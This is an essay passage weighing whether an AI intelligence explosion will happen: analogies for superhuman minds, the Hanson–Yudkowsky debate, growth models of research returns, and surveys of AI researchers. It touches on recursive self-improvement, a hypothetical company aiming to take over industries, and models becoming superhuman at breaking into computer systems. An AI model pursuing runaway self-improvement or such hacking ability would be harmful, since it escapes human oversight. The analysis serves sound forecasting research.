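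An organization like the scribe's granary is a small-scale version of Bostrom's collective superintelligence. It is reassuringly familiar because people have long dealt with organizations more capable than themselves, through law, competition and the press. They also know that such organizations can be remarkably stupid. The granary was better than the scribe at managing grain, but probably not at anything else.

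Organizations are also slow. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can try to stop the thief, but no faster than any other person could. The company's planning went into hiring the employee and setting up procedures beforehand, perhaps over months. A collective of AI systems need not have this weakness, because its members could exchange messages much faster than people can arrange a meeting.

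Adding members may also help much less than one would hope. A commenter on the guide reports comparing four lists of important discoveries and finding that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, which roughly cancelled the growth in the number of scientists. The commenter blames the way science is organized, while others reply that earlier scientists made the easier discoveries. The calculations are the commenter's own and are weak evidence, but which explanation is right matters for AI, because machines might organize themselves better than scientists do but would still be left with the harder discoveries.

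In a March 2026 essay in *Science*, Evans and colleagues use the analogy to predict that any intelligence explosion will come from billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents. They think the idea of a single vast mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. In their view, earlier "intelligence explosions", such as those that followed language and writing, created new kinds of social group rather than upgrading individual brains.

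Some researchers also point to current reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. When these models work on a hard problem, they produce something like an argument among several people who question and correct each other. Strengthening this pattern makes the answers more accurate. The pattern grew when training rewarded only correct answers, even though developers did not teach it to the models.

This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but weaker evidence that the future will have many AI systems rather than one. If one model can hold the whole debate by itself, a single system may get many of the advantages of a society. We also can't learn much about speed from the history. Writing took thousands of years to change the world, while AI agents can copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results in minutes.

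Evans and colleagues write that "in a very real sense" the intelligence explosion is already here, in the debates inside models and in people working with agents. They mean a new form of social intelligence, whereas Chan and colleagues mean years of AI progress compressed into months. The explosion Evans and colleagues describe could be slow or extremely fast, and the agents might well do AI research. So their picture, even if convincing, is no reason yet to lower the probability of an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense.

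### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky often draws intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein marked on it. He puts the idiot and Einstein almost on top of each other, a little to the right of the chimpanzee, and extends the line far past them. He thinks most people would put the two near opposite ends. He argues that their brains have the same parts and that the differences between them are minor adjustments. When he showed this drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

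Unlike the other analogies, this one implies something about speed. If the whole human range is a narrow strip, AI should cross it quickly, and little time would pass between the first machine to match a dull person and the first to surpass every genius.

People have checked this for particular skills. AI Impacts (2020) collected estimates of how long AI took to cross the human range.

| Skill | Range crossed | Time taken |
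|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Sorting images from the ImageNet collection | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

Katja Grace of AI Impacts had already pointed to the chess record in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). For four decades programs beat better and better players, with no sudden leap past all of them at the end. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that human ability occupies a narrow strip. Yet progress in game-playing programs can look fast over a different stretch of their history. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs went from never having won a fair game against a professional to beating the champion Lee Sedol in about six months.

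Yudkowsky's argument is about the brain's design, and a small difference in design can make a large difference in performance. So he may be right that Einstein's brain was barely different from anybody else's, even though Hofstadter is right that Einstein's physics was far better. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* offers evidence that human performance spans a wide range, at least compared with the range below it, but does not try to estimate how much higher performance could go.

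The measured times also reflect progress made by human researchers using the computers of the day. They are evidence against the claim that AI always crosses the human range quickly, but they can't show how long the crossing would take once AI systems did the research.

Yudkowsky places a computer the size of Jupiter and characters from science fiction at the far right of the line, and admits that this is generalizing from fictional evidence. He has a better argument in the same essay. If an important insight takes five minutes, a month of waking hours has room for 5,760 of them, and nobody has anything like that many. People clearly use their time badly by this standard, though the five minutes may only come after weeks of failure that no mind could skip.

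### Whether a mind could be beyond us in principle

The chimpanzee analogy suggests that there might be ideas humans can never understand. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued for this possibility in 1989. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. McGinn saw no reason to think that the human mind was free of such limits, and he suspected that they prevent us from understanding the link between the brain and consciousness.

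The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that humans are universal in a similar way, so people can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. If our brains are too slow or our memories too small, we can use paper and computers. On this view, a superintelligence could think faster and remember more than we do, but it couldn't have an explanation that we were incapable of understanding.

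McGinn's series of animals is not strong evidence against Deutsch's view, because Deutsch can reply that humans crossed a threshold that rats and monkeys never reached. Deutsch's comparison with computers doesn't settle the matter either, because someone who worked through a chess program by hand would get the right move but might not know why it was good. To understand the move, they would need an explanation in pieces small enough for a human mind to hold, and nobody has shown that every truth has such an explanation.

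Even if Deutsch is right, limits of time and memory may matter as much as an absolute limit on what humans can understand. Kelly points out that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. He uses this to argue that silicon minds won't think like human ones, but it also applies here. Suppose a chess program examines a billion positions before it moves. A person who checked one position a minute, day and night, would need about 1,900 years to work out that move. The move is within human understanding in Deutsch's sense, but the person couldn't work it out this way in time to use it in the game.

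An intelligence explosion doesn't depend on whether machines could have thoughts that people can't follow, because machines could outdo people at AI research without such thoughts.

### No single ladder

Several of these analogies rely on a ranking of minds from low to high, which Kelly argues does not exist. He asks how anyone would rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel by intelligence. Squirrels remember where they put several thousand acorns, which people can't do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, and he expects a "Cambrian explosion" of different kinds of mind rather than a nuclear explosion.

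The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel develop the objection more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Combining all kinds of mental tasks into a total score requires giving each task a weight, and equally reasonable sets of weights can give very different totals.

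This objection applies when a person and a machine are each better at different kinds of task, but not when the machine is better at all of them. Suppose a person scores 6 on one kind of task and 4 on another, while a machine scores 9 and 2. If both kinds count equally, the machine is ahead, by 5.5 to 5. If the second kind counts double, the person is ahead, by about 4.7 to 4.3. There is no fact about which is more intelligent. But a machine that scored 9 and 8 would beat the person whatever the weights were.

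Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains, which is close to this last case. So Kelly goes too far in calling "smarter than humans" meaningless. The objection is much stronger against statements that one mind is a thousand times as intelligent as another, which are part of the philosophers' definition of an intelligence explosion.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such an all-round superintelligence will come. They expect "strange intelligence", which is superhuman at some things, worse than human at others, and sometimes prone to errors that almost no person would make. An image classifier might mistake a slightly altered picture of a strawberry for a toy poodle. They compare this to optical illusions, which make people look foolish without showing that they lack intelligence.

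Kelly makes a similar prediction by analogy with physical strength. He argues that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can run faster, lift more and cut better than we can, but no single machine does everything better than an average person. Even if he is right, the industrial revolution happened without such a machine.

Part of Kelly's case is now out of date. He wrote in 2017 that he could find no evidence of AI improving exponentially by any measure of performance, only of exponentially growing inputs. METR's time horizon has since been doubling every few months. But it doesn't measure intelligence in general, so this growth doesn't affect his argument about ladders.

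### Uneven abilities in 2026

We can use present AI systems to test which analogy comes closest, at least for minds near our own level. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist dated 6 September, describes an uneven mixture of abilities. He considers the intelligence that comes from scaling up deep learning "not directly comparable to human intelligence". He writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure.

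According to OpenAI's own account, reported in Fortune (2026), several research teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now handled much of it. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Researchers also handed over very little high-level planning. This may partly reflect which decisions OpenAI wants people to make, since the company stresses that humans still set its priorities, but the interventions suggest real gaps in the agents' ability.

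The chimpanzee analogy alone would not have led anyone to expect this mix of strengths and weaknesses, since people are not better than chimpanzees at security and worse at finishing an afternoon's work alone. A sped-up human would have been evenly capable across tasks. On Yudkowsky's line, machines should have stayed below the village idiot until shortly before they passed Einstein. In fact, they have been above both in some respects and below both in others at the same time. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's idea of strange intelligence fits much better. The analogy with organizations fits partly, because they too can do remarkable things and then fail at something simple.

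The unevenness may not last, and it does not necessarily protect anyone. Pachocki writes that AI does not have to exceed all human abilities to become very useful or very dangerous, and that "it just needs to surpass enough of them". A LessWrong commentary on *An Alien Mind* adds that AI does not need to be better than humans at everything to make itself so.

Pachocki also finds it increasingly hard to say exactly how capable the models are, because they surpass people in more and more ways. We already face a mild form of the chimpanzee's problem, even though no machine is nearly as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

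### The size of the gap and the way there

Companies show that a group can far surpass each of its members, and chess programs show that a machine can surpass everyone at a task people have practised for centuries. The calculation about fast minds shows that even ordinary human thought would get through an enormous amount of work if it ran quickly enough. Together, these analogies strongly suggest that something could be much more capable than a person, though none of them shows what the upper limit is.

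These analogies have very little bearing on whether an explosion will happen, or how quickly. All except Yudkowsky's line start with a superior mind that already exists. A machine as far above us as we are above chimpanzees could result from one year of runaway progress or four centuries of patient work, and would be equally hard to understand either way. Yudkowsky's line does imply something about speed, but testing it meant looking up how long chess and Go programs took.

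Based on OpenAI's internal results, Pachocki strongly expects that the present pace of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement. He wants AI companies to slow down until they can meet shared safety standards. The word "alien" describes what he thinks OpenAI is building, but someone who fully accepted that description would still not know whether the second doubling of software efficiency would take 3.4 months or 5.2.

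## Why the evidence does not fix a probability

Researchers can estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion by looking at how often similar things have happened, multiplying the probabilities of the premises, or using a growth model. The estimates range from about 0.1% to 97%, and most of the spread comes from choices that no evidence yet settles.

### What to compare it with

A reference class is a set of similar past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. An insurer sets the premium for a new driver by looking at how often similar drivers have crashed. That works because there are millions of drivers and little doubt about which ones are similar. There has never been an intelligence explosion, and people disagree about which past events it would resemble.

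The economist Robin Hanson compares an intelligence explosion with past changes in the growth of the world economy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to two million years of world output and found three periods, or modes, of steady exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when most lived by farming. In the industrial mode, which he thought the world was still entering, it doubles every 6.3 years. Each new mode was well over a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next jump is of similar size, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

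Hanson repeated the forecast in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, suggesting that machine intelligence at or above the human level could cause the jump. Econlib (2008) quotes him as saying that growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold. In the same year, he put the chance that the old pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

The data behind this are thin. Everything before 10,000 BC rests on two population estimates, and the whole history contains only two or three jumps and no record of times when a jump could have happened but didn't. Hanson's conclusion, in the passage quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, also depends on taking the series of modes seriously and on the next jump resembling the earlier ones.

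Hanson also fitted a sum of four exponentials, which matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. In that model, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years, and a four-year doubling time would mean growth only about four times as fast as today's. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* who had written a paper full of such equations said the data were so bad that sophisticated mathematics might add little to loose debate.

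Growth has been steady for about 120 years, so one could also argue that the jumps are over. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, replies that 120 years is not long enough to rule out another increase, given how much growth has sped up over history. That seems right, but it leaves open a wide range of probabilities for another increase.

Ordinary technologies form a much larger class, and Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* places recent AI in it. When laboratories notice that a new test is within reach, they concentrate on it and the scores rise quickly, which the newsletter calls "a normal technological process". Ordinary technologies hardly ever change the growth rate of the whole economy. According to Hanson, the world has seen thousands of large economic changes but only a handful of fundamental ones. If the counts were three in three thousand, the base rate would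 be 0.1%.

This is compatible with his even odds or better, because one figure is the chance that some new growth mode will arrive, and the other is the chance that a particular innovation will bring it, if all we know about the innovation is that it is large. We also know that AI does research, including research on AI, and a class restricted to technologies that do research on themselves has no earlier members.

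Earlier predictions have also been wrong, including Good's guess of 1978. Under a rule that goes back to Laplace, the chance of success on the next trial after n trials without a success is 1/(n + 2). If every year since Good's 1965 paper counts as a trial, there have been 61 failures, and the chance for next year is about 1.6%. But for most of those years no machine could do any AI research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Someone who starts counting in 2025 has only two failures and gets 25%.

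### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for several weeks on their shared blog about whether to trust such classes at all. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them further, and keep the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It is hard to imagine a better head start, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good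 tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community.

Yudkowsky was flabbergasted by the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI. He granted that past frequencies predict better than detailed reasoning when a problem closely resembles many earlier ones, such as guessing when a project will finish. Engineers can do better still when they know every part precisely, which is how they could plot the course of the first moon rocket before anyone had launched one. He thought a self-improving AI fits neither case, so the best one can do is reason about causes and accept loose conclusions, an approach he called the "weak inside view".

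Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law. Human engineers produced the trend, so he argued that progress should speed up if minds running a million times faster took over from them, and he would be "downright indignant" if it did not. Kurzweil, as Yudkowsky read him, instead extended the trend unchanged through the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought he could predict that progress would speed up, but not by how much, so he would not claim, for example, that a doubling time would halve.

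Hanson answered that everyone uses old concepts to understand new things, and that the only question is which concepts suit the purpose. For example, a hammer's weight helps to predict how hard it hits, and its colour helps to predict how it looks on a wall. He trusted the concepts that economists use to study growth because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, whereas hardly anyone else had used Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky objected that those economists had only ever studied humans. He also complained that by using the word "singularity" for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI alike, Hanson came close to assuming his conclusion.

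Yudkowsky made his own comparisons, to the origin of life and the origin of human minds, and Hanson asked why anyone should accept that list. I find no good answer in Yudkowsky's posts.

He admitted that if he had seen how things turned out on a hundred planets like ours, he would have talked about those instead.

The two also disagreed less about growth than one might think from their argument. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. But that is a narrow scenario, and Hanson gave at least even odds that the earlier jumps in growth would continue, which on his figures means a world economy that doubles within weeks.

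Yudkowsky came closest to deriving a number when he argued from ignorance. He pointed out that the stretch between a week and a century is narrow on a scale of all possible durations, so an AI that takes off at all will probably need less than a week or more than a century. He called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument, and it is naive, because the result depends on the range of durations chosen. Measured in powers of ten, the stretch from a week to a century covers about 6% of the scale from the shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe, but 67% of the scale from a day to a thousand years.

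Hanson compared this kind of reasoning to a bad business plan. Suppose a company's founders try many models of demand, and demand grows slowly in half of them and explosively in the rest. An investor should not conclude that explosive growth has a decent chance, because very few million-dollar investments return billions. Yudkowsky replied that such successes do happen, citing Microsoft and Google. Hanson's warning still applies to today's growth equations, in which every value of p above 1 gives an explosion.

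Events since 2008 don't show whose method was better. Hanson guessed that computer copies of human brains would come before directly designed AI, but AI has advanced much further than brain copying. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed mind could begin with a small group of programmers as its teachers, but the leading systems began by learning from much of the internet.

### Multiplying the premises

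Good's argument, written out in full, has five premises and the condition that nothing outside the loop interferes, so six things have to hold. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. At 90% each, it is about 0.53. Two people who think each of the six is likely, and whose estimates differ by only ten percentage points, can therefore disagree about whether all six will probably hold.

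Dependence between the premises can greatly change the chance that all six hold. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI research is well suited to machines. If it is, each premise has a 95% chance of holding, and if it isn't, each has a 45% chance. Each premise still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all six hold is now 52%, about twice the 26% it would be if they were independent. Six claims with an 80% chance each can have a joint probability anywhere from zero, if their failures hardly overlap, to 80%, if they only fail together.

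Multiplying also covers only one route to the outcome. A software loop might stall while a loop through chip factories and robots succeeded. If the software route has a 26% chance and an independent route has 20%, the chance that at least one works is 41%. (The real routes share premises, since none of them works if AI cannot match human researchers, and this would lower the figure.)

Yudkowsky uses an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes to show why people undervalue alternatives. A prosecutor rarely tells the jury that the defendant killed a colleague either to hide an embezzlement, out of jealousy, or in revenge for a blocked promotion. Several possible motives make guilt more probable than any one of them does, but listing them would sound weak.

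Some critics think that long chains of premises produce low estimates whatever the subject. Few people like to say they are 99% sure of anything about the future, so they give each premise a somewhat lower probability, and multiplying these probabilities makes the total much lower. The result also depends on how finely somebody divides the argument. Six premises at 90% each give a total of 53%. If each premise is split into two steps and every step also gets 90%, the total falls to 28%, although the claim is the same. Each step would need about 95% to leave the total unchanged. People also forget that each figure should be the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones are true.

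Vivid stories bias people in the opposite direction. Near the end of the debate, when Yudkowsky asked him to imagine having unlimited power, Hanson remarked that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of dramatic stories. Each added detail makes a story less probable but often easier to believe. Yudkowsky knew this, so he tried to imagine several futures instead of one. He also checked whether an argument would still fit on a T-shirt, because an argument that short can't depend on many details all being true. Both biases are probably real, but nobody has measured either for this question, so there is no way to correct for them.

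### Reading it off the growth model

The growth model looks more promising because so much depends on whether a single number, the returns to research effort r, is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives three 90% intervals for r, which a little arithmetic converts into probabilities that r is above 1.

The calculation requires an assumption about how r is distributed. If r is lognormal, meaning that its natural logarithm follows a bell curve, the center of that curve lies halfway between the logarithms of the interval's two ends. Since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its center, the standard deviation is the distance between those logarithms divided by 3.29.

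For computer vision, the interval for r runs from 0.727 to 2.094, so the natural logarithm of r has a midpoint of 0.210 and a standard deviation of 0.322. An r of 1 has a logarithm of 0, which is 0.65 standard deviations below the midpoint. About 74% of the curve lies above that point.

| Subfield | Chance that r is above 1 | Chance that r is above 1.33 | Chance that r is above 1 after dividing it by three |
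|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 74% | 40% | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51% | 32% | 3.5% |
| Language models | 97% | 84% | 7.5% |

These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, because they assume that the model is right and will still hold in a laboratory where AI does all the research. They also depend on the lognormal shape, which gives reinforcement learning a central value of 1.01, whereas Chan and colleagues' central estimates are all at least 1.2. With a centre of 1.2 and the same lower end, the 51% becomes about 60%.

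An r barely above 1 would also make very little difference in practice. If β is 1 and r is 1.05, software has to become 10²⁰ times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast. If β is still 1 but software can become at most a thousand times as efficient, r has to be above about 1.33 for progress to become ten times as fast, which is why the table includes that threshold.

The last column applies Ho and Whitfill's correction for scarce computing power, which lowers the chance for language models from 97% to 7.5%. Someone who gives the corrected and uncorrected versions even odds gets 52%, and someone who is 80% sure of the correction gets 25%. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates are little help in choosing between the versions.

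### If the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a rule for allowing for the chance that an argument is mistaken. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand when the report is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Flaws are not rare. In one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

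Ord and his co-authors add that the correction hardly matters when the original estimate is moderate, since it might turn 10% into 10.001%. This holds only if a flaw is unlikely, and Ho and Whitfill write that nobody should be too surprised if their growth equation is badly wrong for an intelligence explosion. Even if progress has a 74% chance of continuing to accelerate when the model is right, the overall chance depends on guesses about how likely the model is to be right and how likely continued acceleration is if the model is wrong.

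| Chance that the model is right | Overall, if the chance without the model is 10% | Overall, if it is 50% | Overall, if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68% | 72% | 75% |
| 50% | 42% | 62% | 77% |
| 20% | 23% | 55% | 79% |

Someone who is 90% sure of the model does not need to be careful about the other guess, because it changes the answer by only seven percentage points. For someone who is 20% sure, it changes the answer by 56 points. Better measurements of r would not help much with that guess, because r may not be what matters if the model is wrong.

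Ord and colleagues recommend looking for a second, independent argument, which would help because the conclusion would lose its support only if both arguments failed. But most published estimates start from the same equation, so if one is wrong, the others probably are too. It can also be hard to see how much guessing goes into an elaborate model. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained in a comment that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that others would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

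### Choices that change the odds

Even a perfect model of AI research would not determine the probability of an intelligence explosion, because people may decide to slow or prevent one. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider limiting how far capabilities can rise within a given period, and to prepare ways of pausing particular AI research projects in data centres. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions enforced pauses at set levels of capability and bans on some kinds of self-improvement.

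Suppose there is a 40% chance that governments slow the companies down, and that the chance of an intelligence explosion is 15% if they do and 60% if they don't. The overall chance is then 42%. Two people who agree on all these figures can still give different estimates, because one may say 60%, assuming the companies press ahead, while the other says 42%, allowing for the chance that governments slow them down.

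A government deciding whether to act should not use the 42% estimate, because it already includes a guess about what the government will do. If an official decided 42% was tolerable and dropped the plan, the probability would rise to 60%.

A forecast can also affect the outcome it predicts. If most people believed an explosion was likely, governments might impose restrictions that prevent it, or companies might race harder to be first. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are already deploying more capital, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

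How much people could do to stop an intelligence explosion depends on how much warning they get. Hanson pointed out that if an explosion took two years and became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of. Any guess about whether people will intervene therefore depends partly on how fast and how visible one expects the explosion to be.

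### A range, or no number at all

Because so much guesswork is involved, some people think it is better to give a range, or no number at all. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds can be measured, from uncertainty, where they cannot. John Maynard Keynes held that some probabilities have no numerical value, and in 1937 he gave the price of copper twenty years ahead as an example of something we simply do not know. Philosophers now often speak of imprecise credences, where a person holds a set of probabilities, such as everything from 10% to 80%, and sees no reason to prefer any one of them.

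The usual reply is that decisions imply a probability anyway. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would save $5 billion if there were an explosion. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of an explosion is above 20%, so a government that declines it is acting as if the probability were lower. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Peter Norvig: "Refusing to bet is like refusing to allow time to pass." *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) cites the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* without large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with rough and contested probabilities, since doing nothing is one of the options.

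This is a good argument for making decisions, but it doesn't show that everyone has a precise probability. Declining the precaution implies only that the government treats the probability as below 20%. Someone with a range of probabilities can even act in a way that no single probability explains. For example, if a ticket pays $1 in the event of an intelligence explosion, an investor might refuse both to buy one for 20 cents and to sell one for 60 cents. Buying is favorable at any probability above 20%, and selling at any probability below 60%, so anyone with a single probability would favor at least one of the trades. Defenders of precise probabilities count this against the investor, because making both trades would have earned her 40 cents for certain.

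A decision often needs only a range of probabilities. If a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 2%, it doesn't matter where between 10% and 80% the right figure lies. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that very high stakes make the threshold this low. It considers the objection that anybody could then justify almost anything by inventing a big enough catastrophe, and replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But if a precaution is so expensive that it is worth taking only at a probability above 50%, people with the same evidence and the same range can reasonably disagree about whether to take it.

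## The probabilities that researchers and forecasters give

Many people have nonetheless made numerical estimates about an intelligence explosion, or about the steps that would lead to one. Few of them answered the same question, and seemingly trivial changes in wording have shifted the answers by decades.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts ran the largest survey, in the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. Most questions went to only some of the respondents, and 299 of them assessed the argument for an intelligence explosion.

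These 299 respondents read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop "could" make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. They then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, and 53% chose "about even chance", "likely" or "quite likely".

The answers don't show that most researchers give an explosion at least even odds. "About even chance" covered everything from 41% to 60%, so some who chose it could have meant less than 50%. The argument also assumes that AI does nearly all research, and respondents didn't have to say whether that would ever happen. And since it claims only that the loop could cause an explosion, someone who thought one possible but unlikely could consistently call the argument "quite likely" to be correct.

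Respondents to the survey also estimated what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", the point where unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of that point and an 80% chance within thirty. For AI vastly better than humans, the median estimates were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

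These medians have barely changed since 2016, although the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2047, with almost all of that shift occurring between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 apparently led researchers to expect such machines sooner, without changing their views on what would happen next. That may be reasonable, because fast progress by human researchers is weak evidence about whether machines could keep accelerating it. Respondents may also have answered from a general impression that they never revisited.

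To forecast human-level AI, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The dates should be closer, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. The second group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. Some may also have pictured businesses adopting the machines, despite being told to ignore adoption.

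The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached, and the other half gave the chances for fixed years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers put a 50% chance at 17 years and the second group's at 34. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

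Surveys from different years are also hard to compare because they can define the milestone differently. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that found even odds of a machine matching a typical human in most professions by around 2040 to 2050. The 2016 survey put even odds at 2061, but AI Impacts had deliberately chosen a harder milestone, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains.

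The respondents also differed. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were among the hundred most cited AI authors, while 72 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, a field that probably attracts people who expect it soon. Following the same people over time avoids this problem, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) had so few repeat respondents that the shift in their forecast, from 2062 in 2016 to 2076 in 2019, could have been chance.

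### Interviews at the companies and universities

Interviews give no percentages but show more of researchers' reasoning. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

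Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in sixteen interviews. Eleven interviewees cited computing power as a constraint, and five cited data.

The company researchers mostly saw a clear path from existing systems to automated AI research, while academics more often thought this automation would need new ideas. However, one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected the change to be gradual. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that producing ideas was easy and that telling good ones from bad ones was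 the bottleneck.

Some of this split may come from differences in what people have observed. One researcher who had worked at a company said that insiders had watched several years of objections turn out to be false. Workplace culture may also contribute. Company staff said their leaders encouraged them to discuss recursive improvement, whereas one PhD student said that academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

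The group comparison is suggestive at best, because Field and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the transcripts into categories and found ten of the interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. The definitions of an intelligence explosion also vary. One refers to exponential growth, which a loop with an r of exactly 1 would produce, and another to explosive growth beyond human comprehension. A researcher could easily expect the first but doubt the second.

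### Forecasts built on models

In March 2025 Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, estimated a 30% to 60% chance of a software-driven explosion, assuming that AI can do all AI R&D, that the stock of hardware stops growing at that point, and that nobody intervenes. They gave the figure in a footnote because they worried that readers would anchor on it.

The range makes sense given their estimate of r. They first put it at about 1 to 4, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers would no longer have a growing supply of chips. The threshold of 1 is the midpoint of the second range in proportional terms, so the estimate roughly implies that r is about as likely to be below the threshold as above it. They thought an explosion of some kind was more likely than this because hardware would probably keep improving.

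Davidson and Houlden then estimated the size of the burst in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They gave about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A speed-up of just over threefold meets the first threshold, so much of the 60% covers outcomes that a stricter definition of an intelligence explosion would exclude.

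The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its forecasts repeatedly. Its scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, depicts AI advancing from roughly human level to superintelligence during 2027. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's own forecast was later than the scenario's. He expected an "automated coder" in late 2029, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of software engineers. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that date to mid-2028.

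In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and changed their method. Their model had relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knew how long a task an automated coder would have to manage, so they now preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up programmers.

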